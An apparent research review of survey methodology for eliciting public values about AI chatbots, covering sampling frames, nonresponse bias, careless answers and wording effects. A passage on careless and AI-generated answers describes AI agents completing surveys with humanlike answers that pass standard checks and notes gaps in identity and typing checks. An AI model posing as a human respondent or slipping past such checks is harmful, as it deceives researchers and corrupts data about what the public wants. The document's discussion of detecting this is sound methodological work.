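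Two other assessments agree in part. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of online nonprobability surveys*, an earlier test of nine opt-in samples from eight vendors, found that accuracy varied a great deal by vendor. The best sample had an average estimated bias of 5.8 points, and the next best 7.2. Dutwin (2025) writes that opt-in panels often come close to national benchmarks but become less stable for subgroups. Dutwin is an executive at NORC, a research organization that runs a probability panel, and so has a commercial interest in the comparison.

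Probability panels also have substantial errors. *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels* (Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar, 2026) combined 44 studies from 12 countries and found an average relative bias of 23%. Relative bias is the error divided by the benchmark, so an estimate of 12.3% for something true of 10% of people has a relative bias of 23% but an error of 2.3 percentage points. The bias was larger for sensitive topics. The review did not include opt-in panels for comparison.

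Election polls provide the main evidence against the superiority of probability samples. Verasight, a company that sells survey samples, cites an analysis of 355 polls of likely voters from the last two months of the 2020 US presidential campaign. The 81 polls with probability samples had a higher average error (6%) than the other polls, and all of them overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote. The 2021 Pew study also found exceptions. All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, whereas two of the opt-in samples came within 1 point. Both kinds of sample estimated the candidates' vote shares well.

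On balance, the evidence favors probability panels for describing a whole population, and more strongly for describing young or Hispanic adults. It is less clear how far this applies to value elicitation, because the benchmarks measure facts and behavior, and none of these studies included questions about how a chatbot should behave. An error of 6 points on food stamps or employment does not imply the same error on whether an AI should be obedient.

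### Whom the sample should represent

A sampling frame can only be judged against a target population, and people who work on AI disagree about what that population should be. Different projects have targeted a company's users, the adults of one country, and people worldwide. Tahaei and colleagues want researchers to design surveys with the communities that AI affects, and object to the field's reliance on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.

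Users have a strong claim to be included because they deal with the model's responses directly and know where it fails, but their interests can conflict with other people's. In OpenAI's prompt about the manager who wants to avoid hiring women, the manager is the user, and the women who would miss out on the job may never have used a chatbot. Including everyone affected would give those women a say, and Huang and colleagues observe that people whom a system harms disproportionately are well placed to recognize the harm. But no list of everyone affected by a chatbot exists, so researchers must decide whose stake is large enough before recruiting.

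Citizenship offers a more definite boundary. Countries already have population registers or address files, and citizens can claim a right to set the rules for products sold where they live. But developers release the same model in many countries, so a constitution drafted by Americans would also govern its answers to Kenyans. Targeting all of humanity avoids that problem but makes a good frame much harder to build. The eighth round of Global Dialogues averaged only about 16 participants per country, all of them online. Organizers would also have to decide whether to count people equally, which gives the most populous countries the most influence, or to count countries equally.

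A frame can suit one of these targets but not another. The list of Claude.ai accounts is close to ideal for learning what Claude users want, which was Anthropic's stated purpose, but it leaves out 94% of US adults. A file of US home addresses covers nearly all US adults but almost none of the rest of humanity. If the target is chatbot users, the address file includes too many people (over-coverage), because about half the adults at those addresses do not use chatbots. Over-coverage is easier to correct than under-coverage because one question at the start of the survey can identify people outside the target, while people missing from the frame are never invited.

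Whether the familiarity screen improves the sample also depends on the target population. It removes over-coverage in a study of Americans who follow AI news but creates coverage error in a study of all US adults. Rodemann and colleagues argue that leaving the population unstated in effect means assuming that the sample is sufficient for the project's purpose, which they call the strongest assumption of all. Statistics cannot settle who ought to have a say, but if developers name the target population in advance, others can check whether the frame fits it.

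### Better frames and what they cost

For a national target, the most direct remedy is to use an existing probability panel. Pew's American Trends Panel, which Gottfried and colleagues used, recruits from a US Postal Service address file that covers an estimated 90 to 98% of the population. Pew mails a random sample of households a letter with a small payment, asking the adult with the next birthday to join the panel. Those who join are invited to later surveys. If opinion differed by 15 points between people in the file and people missing from it, leaving out the missing 2 to 10% would cause a bias of 0.3 to 1.5 points. This estimate doesn't include any bias from people who are invited but never join, who are the majority of those invited.

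Recruiting by mail brings in people without internet access, who then need a way to answer. Until June 2024, Pew gave tablets and data plans to panel members without internet at home. It now interviews some members by telephone, including 189 of the 5,119 respondents in February 2026. Ivanovska and colleagues describe other panels that recruit both by mail and in person, and some that collect some answers on paper or face to face.

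Probability panels cost more than opt-in samples. Ivanovska and colleagues explain that the available frames require recruitment by mail or in person, though a panel still costs less than recruiting a new random sample for every survey. Pew pays each respondent $5 to $15 per survey, with higher amounts for groups that are harder to reach. For 5,119 people, that comes to between about $26,000 and $77,000, before the cost of recruitment, telephone interviewers or staff. International projects cost even more, because they would have to combine separate national samples and conduct interviews in person in countries where most people are offline.

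A probability panel might also have made the familiarity screen less necessary for keeping out spam. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) notes that such panels can prevent bots and fake respondents from completing surveys. People who know little about AI would still need some preparation. For communities with little exposure to generative AI, Huang and colleagues recommend teaching participants more about what the systems can and cannot do and giving them more time to deliberate.

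A project that cannot afford a better frame can still estimate the bias from its screen by putting its most important statements to a separate sample of people who fail the screen and comparing their votes with those of the main participants. With 400 votes from each group, the standard error of the gap would be at most about 3.5 percentage points. If the screen excludes 42% of the population, the bias is 0.42 times the gap, so its standard error would be at most about 1.5 points. This is precise enough to detect a bias of 6 points, provided that the people who fail the screen and agree to vote resemble those who fail it and decline.

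## Nonresponse and volunteering: who takes part

A sampling frame determines who can be invited to a study, but invitees decide whether to take part. People who find AI exciting are more likely to spend half an hour answering questions about it than people who find it tedious. If the two groups would also give different answers, the results have nonresponse bias. Members of opt-in panels often pick studies from a list, so researchers may not know how many people saw a study and skipped it.

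### How unequal willingness biases a result

Survey researchers describe a person's willingness with a response propensity, the probability that the person would answer if invited. Someone with a propensity of 10% is five times as likely to end up in the results as someone with a propensity of 2%. The average among respondents is therefore an average over the whole population in which each person counts in proportion to their propensity. It differs from the population's true average by

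bias ≈ covariance of response propensity and answer ÷ average response propensity

The covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. If willing and unwilling people have the same opinions on average, the covariance and the bias are both zero.

Suppose half of a population are AI enthusiasts, and a researcher invites 5,000 enthusiasts and 5,000 other people to say whether they agree with a principle for chatbots.

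| Group | Response rate | True support | Respondents | Respondents who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 10% | 80% | 500 | 400 |
| Everyone else | 2% | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 6% | 65% | 600 | 450 |

True support is 65%, but 450 of the 600 respondents agree, so the survey estimate is 75%. The formula gives the same 10-point bias. The average of propensity times support is (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.50)/2 = 0.045, and the product of the two averages is 0.06 × 0.65 = 0.039. The covariance is the difference between these, 0.006. Dividing it by the average propensity of 0.06 gives 0.10.

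### Why the response rate is a poor guide

If the researcher doubled the response rate in both groups, to 20% and 4%, measured support would still be 75%, because enthusiasts would still outnumber the others five to one. A reminder that appealed only to enthusiasts, and so produced rates of 20% and 2%, would raise the overall response rate from 6% to 11% but increase the bias, with measured support rising to 77%. Only a change that brought the two rates closer together would reduce the bias.

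Studies of real surveys have found that response rates predict bias poorly. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites Groves and Peytcheva's 2008 compilation of 59 specialized studies, which found very little correlation between response rates and bias. In their slide presentation *Nonresponse Bias*, Brick and Tourangeau reanalyzed 959 estimates from those studies. Higher response rates tended to go with smaller relative biases (a correlation of −0.191), but differences in response rates accounted for less than 4% of the variation in bias. Bias also varied a great deal between questions in the same study.

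Some surveys show little nonresponse bias despite low response rates, while others show bias despite higher rates. The National Research Council describes a comparison between a five-day Pew survey with a 25% response rate and a longer, more rigorous survey with a 50% rate. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven. Pew Research Center found only limited bias in telephone polls with response rates of around 9%. A Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate, however, produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than the census estimate. Verasight quotes an analysis of the 2020 American National Election Study, which found that Donald Trump's supporters were less likely to take part, even though the study had a response rate of 36.7%.

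Nonresponse bias can also change over time. According to Brookings, researchers linked a major US economic survey to tax records and found that nonresponse did not bias income estimates before the COVID-19 pandemic but has biased them upward since 2020. They could detect this only because the tax records also covered people who had not answered. AI projects have no such record of what nonrespondents want from a chatbot.

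The National Research Council reports that people who do volunteer work answer surveys at higher rates than people who don't, so surveys with lower response rates usually overstate how common volunteering is. This may be the most relevant finding for value elicitation, because helping to write rules for an AI system is also a kind of civic act and may attract people who are unusually cooperative or concerned about the common good. They might also give more support to principles about helping others. This is plausible but untested for the AI projects.

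### What weighting can repair

Weighting would remove the bias in the example if the researcher knew which respondents were enthusiasts. Counting each of the 500 enthusiasts as 0.6 of a person and each of the 100 others as 3 people would give both groups a total weight of 300, matching their equal shares of the population. Measured support would then be 65%.

The correction increases random error because the result now depends heavily on 100 people. Statisticians measure this effect with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 600² ÷ (500 × 0.6² + 100 × 3²) = 333, so the 600 weighted answers have about as much random error as 333 equally weighted ones.

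To apply these weights, the researcher must ask respondents about their enthusiasm and know how common it is in the population. A census gives population figures for age and sex but not for enthusiasm about AI. Suppose the researcher weights by age instead, and enthusiasts make up 70% of the younger half of the population and 30% of the older half. The weighted result would be 74%, which removes only 1 of the 10 points of bias, because enthusiasts would still be five times as likely as others to respond within each age group.

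The National Research Council reports that women were more likely than men to respond to a US survey on adult education, and that weighting by sex corrected the resulting bias. It also cites research on volunteering, where volunteers responded at higher rates than non-volunteers even within demographic groups, so the usual weighting could not correct the bias.

Anthropic Public Record, the survey of 51,993 Americans, is closer to the second case. Anthropic weighted the results by state and demographic group, but not by AI use. Of the people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI at all. If the weighted sample had 10 percentage points too many daily users and 10 points too few non-users, it would understate worry about job loss by 1.6 points, which is more than the published national margin of error of 0.6 points.

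The same imbalance would hardly affect some other results. Among people who used AI daily both at work and in private, 74% wanted the government to be involved in AI, compared with 71% of the whole sample. Researchers don't need to correct for AI use on questions where users and non-users agree, but they must measure use to find these questions.

One remedy is to ask panel members about chatbot use in the same words as a good probability survey, then weight the panel to match that survey's results. This would correct for differences in use but not for all differences in enthusiasm, since some people use chatbots reluctantly because an employer requires it. Another remedy is to follow up a random sample of the people who declined and persuade as many as possible to answer a few important questions. The National Research Council warns that such follow-ups are expensive and need high response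 rates of their own.

Nonresponse is easier to check in projects that return to the same people. For example, 685 of the roughly 1,000 original CoVal participants returned for the follow-up study. Researchers can compare the first-round rankings of those who returned with the rankings of those who did not, to see whether people with particular preferences were less likely to return.

### Why large volunteer samples can mislead

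Nonresponse bias, like other biases, does not shrink as the sample grows. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much accuracy a large sample loses to it. Meng's identity starts from a version of the nonresponse formula that replaces each person's propensity with what the person actually did, recorded as 1 for taking part and 0 for not taking part:

error = covariance of participation and answer ÷ share of the population that took part

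A covariance equals the correlation between two quantities multiplied by both of their standard deviations. If *n* of *N* people took part, the participating share is *f* = *n*/*N*, and the standard deviation of participation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing this by *f* leaves √((1 − *f*)/*f*), which is the same as √((*N* − *n*)/*n*). The identity is therefore

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

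Here *ρ* is the correlation across the population between taking part and the answer, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that divides the population evenly. The identity is exact for any sample, provided the recorded answers are accurate.

In a random sample, *ρ* differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 1/√*N*. This cancels the effect of the population's size, which is why 1,000 randomly chosen people can describe a country about as well as a city. Among volunteers, *ρ* depends on people's reasons for taking part and does not shrink as the population grows. Their effective sample size, meaning the size of a random sample with the same total error, is approximately

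effective sample size ≈ *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*ρ*²

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election, using data from a large academic survey that implied a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting one's vote and supporting Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The typical error would be about 2.5 percentage points, nearly 40 times the conventional margin of error for 2.3 million answers.

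Researchers cannot calculate *ρ* from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample took part. They also need the true answer from another source, such as an election result. For the vaccination campaign of 2021, they could use the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts of doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these counts with three surveys' estimates of how many adults had received a first dose.

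| Survey | Respondents | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 per week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

Both large surveys overstated vaccination. In April 2021, the Delphi–Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10. A correlation of only about 0.01 between taking part and being vaccinated was enough to produce an error of 17 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals of the small Axios–Ipsos survey contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

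The two large surveys selected people at random, Delphi–Facebook from active Facebook users and the Household Pulse from addresses for which the Census Bureau had an email address or cell phone number. Their errors came from people missing from those lists and people who chose not to answer. Delphi–Facebook weighted mainly by age and gender. In its weighted sample for March, 21% of respondents had no more than a high school education, compared with 39% of US adults. In the Household Pulse data, this group was less likely to have received a vaccine. Education explains only part of the error, because the Household Pulse weighted by education and race and was still off by more than 10 points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and rural residence, which neither large survey used as weights, also contributed.

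To separate the effects of weighting and recruitment, Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey by age and gender alone. Its error increased by 1 point, to an overestimate of 2 points, while Delphi–Facebook was off by 11 points in the same period. Better recruitment therefore accounted for more of Axios–Ipsos's advantage than better weighting did. Its panel had recruited people by mail from a list of home addresses and supplied tablets and internet access to those without them.

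The comparison has some weaknesses. Axios–Ipsos worded its question differently, asking whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine and offering "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. The CDC's counts were also imperfect, though an error of 5% in them would still leave Delphi–Facebook 14 to 20 points too high. Small surveys are not reliably more accurate, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the CDC's figure. The organizers of Delphi–Facebook had intended it mainly for comparisons between places, groups and dates. But both large surveys overstated how fast vaccination was rising, so comparing one month with another did not cancel out their biases.

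### Anthropic's 80,508 volunteers

Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 Claude users are a large volunteer sample. Suppose someone used them to estimate the views of the world's roughly 5.8 billion adults on a question that divides those adults evenly. The factor √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) would be about 268. If the correlation between taking part and the answer were 0.001, the error would be 0.001 × 268 × 0.5 = 0.134, or about 13 percentage points, which is about the typical error of a random sample of 14 people.

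A correlation of 0.001 between taking part and answering yes is large for this sample. Even if every participant answered yes, the correlation could not exceed about 0.0037, because almost no one in the world took part. If 50% of all adults would say yes, a correlation of 0.001 means that 63% of participants do. Whether the true gap is that large depends on the question, since AI users in Anthropic Public Record differed from other people on job loss but hardly at all on government involvement.

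Anthropic does not claim that the interviews represent all adults. It describes the participants as active users who had already found enough value in Claude to keep using it, and says Claude.ai users probably skew toward early adopters. It also notes that the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns, which may have encouraged positive answers. The Decoder, reporting on the interviews' findings about work, adds that only people with personal accounts took part. People who use AI on their own are more likely than employees whose company provided it to say that it gave them new abilities.

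Volunteering can bias the results even if they are meant to describe only Claude users. The invitation went to every account holder but was open for only one week, so people who use Claude every day were probably more likely to see it. Anthropic could check this by comparing how often participants and other account holders use Claude, and could then weight the interviews to correct for any difference.

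### Missing votes within a study

People who take part in a study may still leave some of it unanswered. In Collective Constitutional AI, 1,002 people could in principle have voted on 275 statements, for a total of 275,550 possible votes. They cast 38,252, which cover at most about 14% of the possible votes. Most of the rest are missing because the average participant saw only a fraction of the statements, not because people refused to answer.

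If the platform chose at random which statements each person saw, and people voted on whatever they saw, the missing votes would add random error but no bias. The random error could still affect the ranking. Huang and colleagues ranked statements by group-aware consensus, which Polis calculates by estimating the share of each opinion group that agrees and multiplying the shares. There were two groups, and the lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in both groups. With about 140 votes per statement divided equally between the groups, each group's share would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the score a standard error of about 0.05. A statement with a true score of 0.70 could easily have ranked above one with a true score of 0.75.

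The gaps cause bias when the people who vote on a statement differ in opinion from those who don't. The nonresponse formula applies here too, with the probability of voting on a statement in place of the probability of joining the study. When participants write the statements, timing is one likely cause of this bias, because a statement submitted late can collect votes only from people who are still taking part or have yet to arrive. Suppose 60% of participants have left before someone submits a statement. If 70% of those who left would have agreed with it, compared with 60% of those who remain, support among all participants would be 66%, but the platform would record 60%. Huang and colleagues observe that the first few voters were more likely than others to see the seed statements, so exposure depended on when people arrived.

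Unequal effort has a similar effect. Someone who votes on 100 statements influences more scores than someone who stops at 30. In OpenAI's study of its Model Spec, a participant who ranked responses to 20 prompts supplied four times as much data as one who stopped at 5. If people who continue longer are more patient or more interested in AI, the combined data overrepresent their opinions. Researchers can correct for this by giving each person the same total weight, but weighting cannot recover people's opinions on statements they never saw.

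Biases of this kind matter most when they differ between statements. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. An error that lowered every score by the same amount would not have changed the selection, but one that affected only statements submitted late could have excluded some of them. To avoid this, organizers could close submissions at a set time and then ask all participants to vote on the statements near the cutoff for selection. With 1,002 votes divided equally between two groups, the standard error of each group's share would fall from about 4 points to 1.6. Other methods predict each person's missing votes, which saves participants' time but introduces prediction errors.

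### Careless, false and AI-generated answers

Some participants do not give real answers. They may click without reading, complete the same study twice, or lie about their age or country to qualify. Eckman and colleagues also describe "motivated misreporting", in which people learn that answering yes brings follow-up questions and start answering no. For example, if people have to mark the harms that worry them and then rate each one they marked, they have a reason to mark fewer.

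The effect on a result depends on how many false respondents there are and how they answer:

bias = share of false respondents × (their average answer − average answer of real respondents)

Suppose 10% of participants on a voting platform press one of three buttons at random, so that a third of their votes are "Agree". A statement that 90% of real participants support would then show 84% agreement. If the two opinion groups had equal shares of random voters and equal real support for the statement, its group-aware consensus would fall from 0.81 to 0.71. Random voters would lower the scores of all popular statements, so they would change the ranking less than the scores. People who agreed with everything would raise the scores of unpopular statements the most. If 10% of participants did this, a statement with 20% real support would show 28%.

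Researchers can catch careless answers by including questions with one correct response, looking for contradictions, and recording how people complete the survey. Eckman and colleagues recommend keeping process data such as the time spent on each screen, the device used and mouse movements, though collecting it raises privacy concerns. A minimum time can identify someone who voted on 30 statements in 20 seconds, but it is less useful against someone who votes carelessly at a normal pace.

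AI systems make false answers much harder to detect. The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI agent could complete online surveys with coherent, humanlike answers and pass nearly all the standard checks. Someone could run many such agents to collect a panel's payments or influence the result, though Westwood's experiment did not measure how common such fraud was. According to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), researchers at Pew see AI-generated responses and fake participants as growing threats to polling but argue that rigorous methods remain reliable.

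Panel companies defend themselves with identity checks, limits on repeated use of the same device or network, and software that looks for pasted text or unnatural typing. These measures make fraud more expensive, but each has a gap. An identity check can exclude an invented person but not a real member who has an agent fill in the questionnaire. Typing checks fail if the agent imitates human typing well enough. It is also hard to tell from the data how well the defenses work, because an undetected agent looks like an ordinary participant. A company could find out by signing up its own test agents and counting how many get through, and would need to repeat the test as AI models improve.

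Probability panels keep out most fake respondents because people can join only if they are randomly selected and invited, but real members can still copy answers from a chatbot.

AI-generated answers would also bias the data that AI developers collect about what people want. Ordinary careless respondents add noise, but a language model's answers consistently favor certain opinions. A developer who used those data for training would be teaching the model partly from another model's answers while describing them as the public's preferences. How often this happens in value elicitation is unknown.

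Some researchers openly use AI-generated answers in place of human ones or alongside them. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) warn that such answers pose particularly serious risks to validity outside clearly labeled pretests, pilot work and exploratory checks. They want researchers to disclose, for every survey that uses AI, which tasks AI performed, how people checked its work, and how many respondents were human. Researchers who use an online panel can report the number of human respondents only as accurately as the panel can tell people from AI agents.

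## Question wording, framing and order

Two surveys of the same people on the same topic can produce different answers because their wording or question order differs. Survey researchers call it a framing effect when answers change with wording that leaves the substance of the question the same. They measure it with a split-ballot experiment, which gives random halves of a sample different versions of a question. Because the halves are random, a difference in answers larger than sampling error must come from the version.

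### Three classic experiments

| Topic | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Public speeches against democracy (1941) | 46% would forbid them | 62% would not allow them |
| A program against a disease expected to kill 600 people (1981) | 72% chose it when told that 200 people would be saved | 22% chose it when told that 400 people would die |
| Letting Communist reporters into the United States (1948) | 36% said yes when asked this first | 73% said yes after a question about American reporters in the Soviet Union |

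Donald Rugg's *Experiments in Wording Questions* first reported that support for forbidding a speech was 16 points lower than support for not allowing it, although the two amount to the same thing. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and found gaps of roughly 20 points. They found much smaller gaps for X-rated films and cigarette advertising, so no single correction fits every topic. One explanation is that both verbs describe an act, and people with weak opinions hesitate to endorse any act, so they say no to both "forbid" and "allow". In the response process, the difference arises during comprehension, because "forbid" sounds harsher, and during mapping, because "yes, forbid" doesn't fit a mild opponent's opinion well. Rules for chatbots can often be worded in similar pairs. "The AI should refuse to discuss suicide methods" and "The AI should not discuss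 suicide methods" could draw different levels of support, though nobody appears to have measured this.

In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease experiment, people chose between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Their explanation concerns integration, the stage at which people combine what came to mind into a judgment. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and each additional life affects the judgment less than the one before. If the felt value of *n* lives grows with √*n*, saving 200 people for certain is worth √200 = 14.1 and the gamble is worth ⅓ × √600 = 8.2, so people would prefer the certain option. When the same outcomes are counted as deaths, the certain option is worth −√400 = −20 and the gamble −⅔ × √600 = −16.3, so they would prefer the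 gamble. A survey about medical chatbots could produce a similar reversal by describing the same system as right 95% of the time or wrong 5% of the time.

Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley's reporter experiment changed only the order of the questions. A question about American reporters brings fairness between countries to mind (retrieval), and people then adjust their next answer to stay consistent (mapping). The order also affected answers to the question about American reporters. Support for letting them into the Soviet Union was 90% when that question came first and 66% when it came second. People might likewise be more willing to let a chatbot write a speech for a candidate they oppose if they have just said it may write one for a candidate they support.

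### The invitation

The invitation to an AI project frames the task before anyone reads the first question. Huang and colleagues invited the participants in Collective Constitutional AI to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The word "rules" presupposes that a chatbot should follow general rules, and it may lead participants to think of commands and prohibitions before the qualities of a good adviser. "Help us" invites them to cooperate with the developer and gives them little opportunity to say that the company should not release the chatbot at all.

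These effects are plausible but untested, since the researchers describe only one invitation. They could have sent half the sample a different invitation, such as "Tell us how AI chatbots should treat people." With about 500 people per version, the difference in support for a statement would have a standard error of at most 3.2 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect an effect as large as Rugg's but not one of 3 points. The researchers' general defense is that they tried to avoid design decisions that would push the process toward or away from any particular result.

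The wording changed again after the vote. People voted on statements such as "AI should be respectful", a form the researchers thought more natural for the public, but the training used "Choose the response that is most respectful". This turned a standard that a response can meet into an instruction to be as respectful as possible. Another principle was to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked the trained model for a very scary story about death, it declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution wrote one. Voters may have been thinking of menacing machines rather than ghost stories. Huang and colleagues considered a template that would have inserted each public statement unchanged, but preferred the style that had worked in earlier training.

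### Seed statements

Seed statements can influence a vote by entering the final list themselves and by shaping what participants write. *Democratic summary of public opinions in free-response surveys* (2019) describes the second effect as partly helpful, because seeds widen people's frame of reference when it is too narrow, but warns that they can also bias the result. Huang and colleagues argue that their 21 seeds probably made no material difference among 275 statements, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them.

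The 21 seed statements in Collective Constitutional AI were a modest number for a Polis conversation. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analyzed 119 Polis conversations and found that organizers typically wrote 23 seeds, which made up 17.6% of the statements in the median conversation by the end. In Collective Constitutional AI, seeds made up about 8%.

Nine of the 21 seeds appear almost word for word in the published constitution, some of them merged with similar statements from participants. They account for 12% of its 75 principles. Seeds had no clear advantage in the vote, since 43% of them made it into the constitution and slightly under half of all statements scored above the cutoff. But five of the nine came from Anthropic's existing constitution, which complicates Huang and colleagues' finding that the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped by roughly 50% in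 their concepts. Their first example of a similar public principle, on the human rights to freedom, universal equality and fair treatment, is one of those five seeds. The two "conflicting public statements" they quote, on the common good and individual liberty, were also seeds.

Participants might have proposed some of the same ideas without the seeds. Two people submitted statements against racism and discrimination that closely resembled a seed. The data don't show whether participants also came up with the ideas in other seeds, because moderators deleted duplicates, which would have included a participant's version of a seed.

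The indirect effect depends on who saw the seeds before writing. Participants had to vote on up to 30 statements before adding their own, so everyone who wrote one before the total passed 30 had already voted on all 21 seeds. Later participants saw fewer seeds on average. The average participant cast about 34 votes. If the platform had picked statements at random, someone who arrived when there were 100 statements would have seen about seven seeds, and someone who arrived at the end, when there were 275, would have seen two or three. About 94% of these last arrivals would have seen at least one.

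Polis does not normally pick at random, however. Gelauff reconstructed from the source code how the platform has chosen statements since 2018, apart from a period in 2025 and 2026 when a software error gave them all equal priority. The priority of a statement is

[(1 − *p*) × (*E* + 1) × *a* × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *S* is the number of votes the statement has received, *a* is roughly the share who agreed, *p* is roughly the share who passed, and *E* measures how strongly the statement separates the opinion groups. The last factor favors new statements, starting at 9 and dropping to 3 after ten votes, which works against seeds. But the formula also favors statements that people agree with. The platform calculates *a* as (agree votes + 1)/(*S* + 2), so after ten votes it is 11/12 for a statement with unanimous agreement and 1/12 for one with unanimous disagreement. The formula squares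 this ratio of 11, so the first statement gets 121 times the priority of the second if they separate the groups equally. Polis would therefore have kept showing popular seeds and shown unpopular ones less often, unless the project's modified version used a different formula.

Whether participants imitate the statements they see is still unclear. In Gelauff's data, a majority agreed with 84% of participants' statements and 70% of the organizers' seed statements. People who have read many agreeable statements may feel pressure to write agreeable ones, or organizers may write more contentious statements than participants do. Gelauff suggests using the software error as a natural experiment, because the software did not prioritize agreeable statements while the error lasted.

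Researchers could also look for imitation in the public records of Collective Constitutional AI. According to The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, the platform's exports list the author of each statement and the time of every vote. Researchers could check whether people who had voted on a particular seed later wrote statements that resembled it. A stronger test would randomly assign participants to two separate conversations with different seeds and compare the resulting constitutions.

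The seeds were few and had no special advantage in the vote, but voters after the first also saw them, contrary to what the defense suggests. The 2019 study of free-response surveys offers a partial remedy. In a poll about the 2016 US presidential election, its researchers wrote six seed responses typical of Clinton supporters and six typical of Trump supporters, then excluded all twelve from the analysis after identifying the opinion groups. Excluding the seeds in Collective Constitutional AI would have removed their direct effect, but not any influence they had on what participants wrote.

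### Preselected prompts, responses and criteria

When participants rank chatbot responses, the researchers usually choose both the prompts and the responses, which narrows what participants can express. In the OpenAI study behind CoVal, participants could rank four responses but could not use the ranking to say that all four were bad. How a response looks also depends on the others shown with it, so one that seems moderate beside three extreme responses can seem timid beside three bold ones.

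*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 7,434 people in the United States to judge AI responses on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. The prompts came mostly from Reddit posts and ranged from neutral questions to angry ones. People approved significantly less of responses to emotionally or politically charged prompts than of responses to neutral prompts on the same issues. The models may have written worse responses to the charged prompts, or the prompts may have made readers less generous. In either case, a developer who tested only neutral prompts would get higher approval than one who also tested charged prompts.

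Which response came out ahead also depended on which ones were included. Stray and colleagues included each model's ordinary response, one-sided responses, and a specially written balanced response with a paragraph for each side. The balanced response came closest to their goal of high and equal approval from both sides on 60% of the issues. No other type did so on more than 15%. If they had included only the models' ordinary responses, a different response would have come out ahead.

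Hitzig and colleagues deliberately chose prompts about disputed values, and they acknowledge that different prompts would have led to different criteria and scores. In their follow-up study, the response that scored higher on the criteria won a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But that study reused 140 of the original prompts, so it did not test how much the choice of prompts mattered.

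The six ready-made criteria probably had a stronger effect on retrieval. Someone who has just rated whether an answer about basic income should discuss work incentives has work incentives in mind. OpenAI partly addressed this by letting people add their own criteria, but the scoring favors the ready-made ones. The average prompt had 15.4 criteria and 16.7 participants. If everyone rated the same six ready-made criteria, each of these received about 17 ratings, while each of the nine or so that participants wrote received one. To score a response, Hitzig and colleagues multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A ready-made criterion therefore counts about twice as much as a participant's own criterion with the same average rating. People probably rate their own criteria more strongly, which would offset part of this difference. To measure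 the effect on retrieval, OpenAI could ask a random half of participants to write their criteria before seeing the ready-made ones.

### The order of topics in an interview

Anthropic's AI interviewer asked Claude users first about their hopes for AI and then about concerns that would counter those hopes. By the logic of the reporter experiment, people who have just described a hope should find it harder to dismiss AI. They may also name fears that mirror their hopes, because those hopes are still on their minds.

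Anthropic raises both possibilities and adds that people may have put less effort into the later questions. It gives evidence against the second possibility, that the order of questions produced the links between hopes and fears. The interviews covered five tensions, each pairing a benefit with a related harm, such as emotional support and dependence. Anthropic argues that an order effect should have made the links about equally strong for all five, but they ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times on its measure.

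This is a reasonable argument against order as the whole explanation, but order may still have strengthened every link somewhat, or some links more than others. The argument also doesn't address the overall tone of the interviews, 67% of which Anthropic classed as positive about AI. Because software conducted the interviews, Anthropic could easily have measured the effect of order directly by starting a random half of them with concerns and comparing the two halves.

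### How much wording matters in questions about AI

Even the name for the technology affects answers. In the 2022 paper *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Markus Langer and colleagues randomly varied the term for systems that make decisions automatically. In two studies with 397 and 622 participants, the term changed how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them.

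Stray and colleagues' study allows a comparison on a much larger scale, because participants rated every response on seven statements. Five were about the response:

- "The AI did a good job of summarizing this issue."
- "I approve of this AI response."
- "This AI response is biased against my view."
- "This AI response is fair."
- "This AI response includes my view."

The other two were about the AI itself: whether participants could trust it, and whether they would turn to it with a question later. Each person rated four responses on a five-point scale, for a total of 208,152 ratings, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1.

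People agreed most readily that a response was fair or summarized the issue well, and least readily that they could trust or would use the AI. Agreement with "I approve" fell in between. The main comparisons held across these statements. Balanced responses scored above 0.60 with both sides, one-sided responses did best with their own side, and the ordinary responses of every model except Grok scored higher among liberals.

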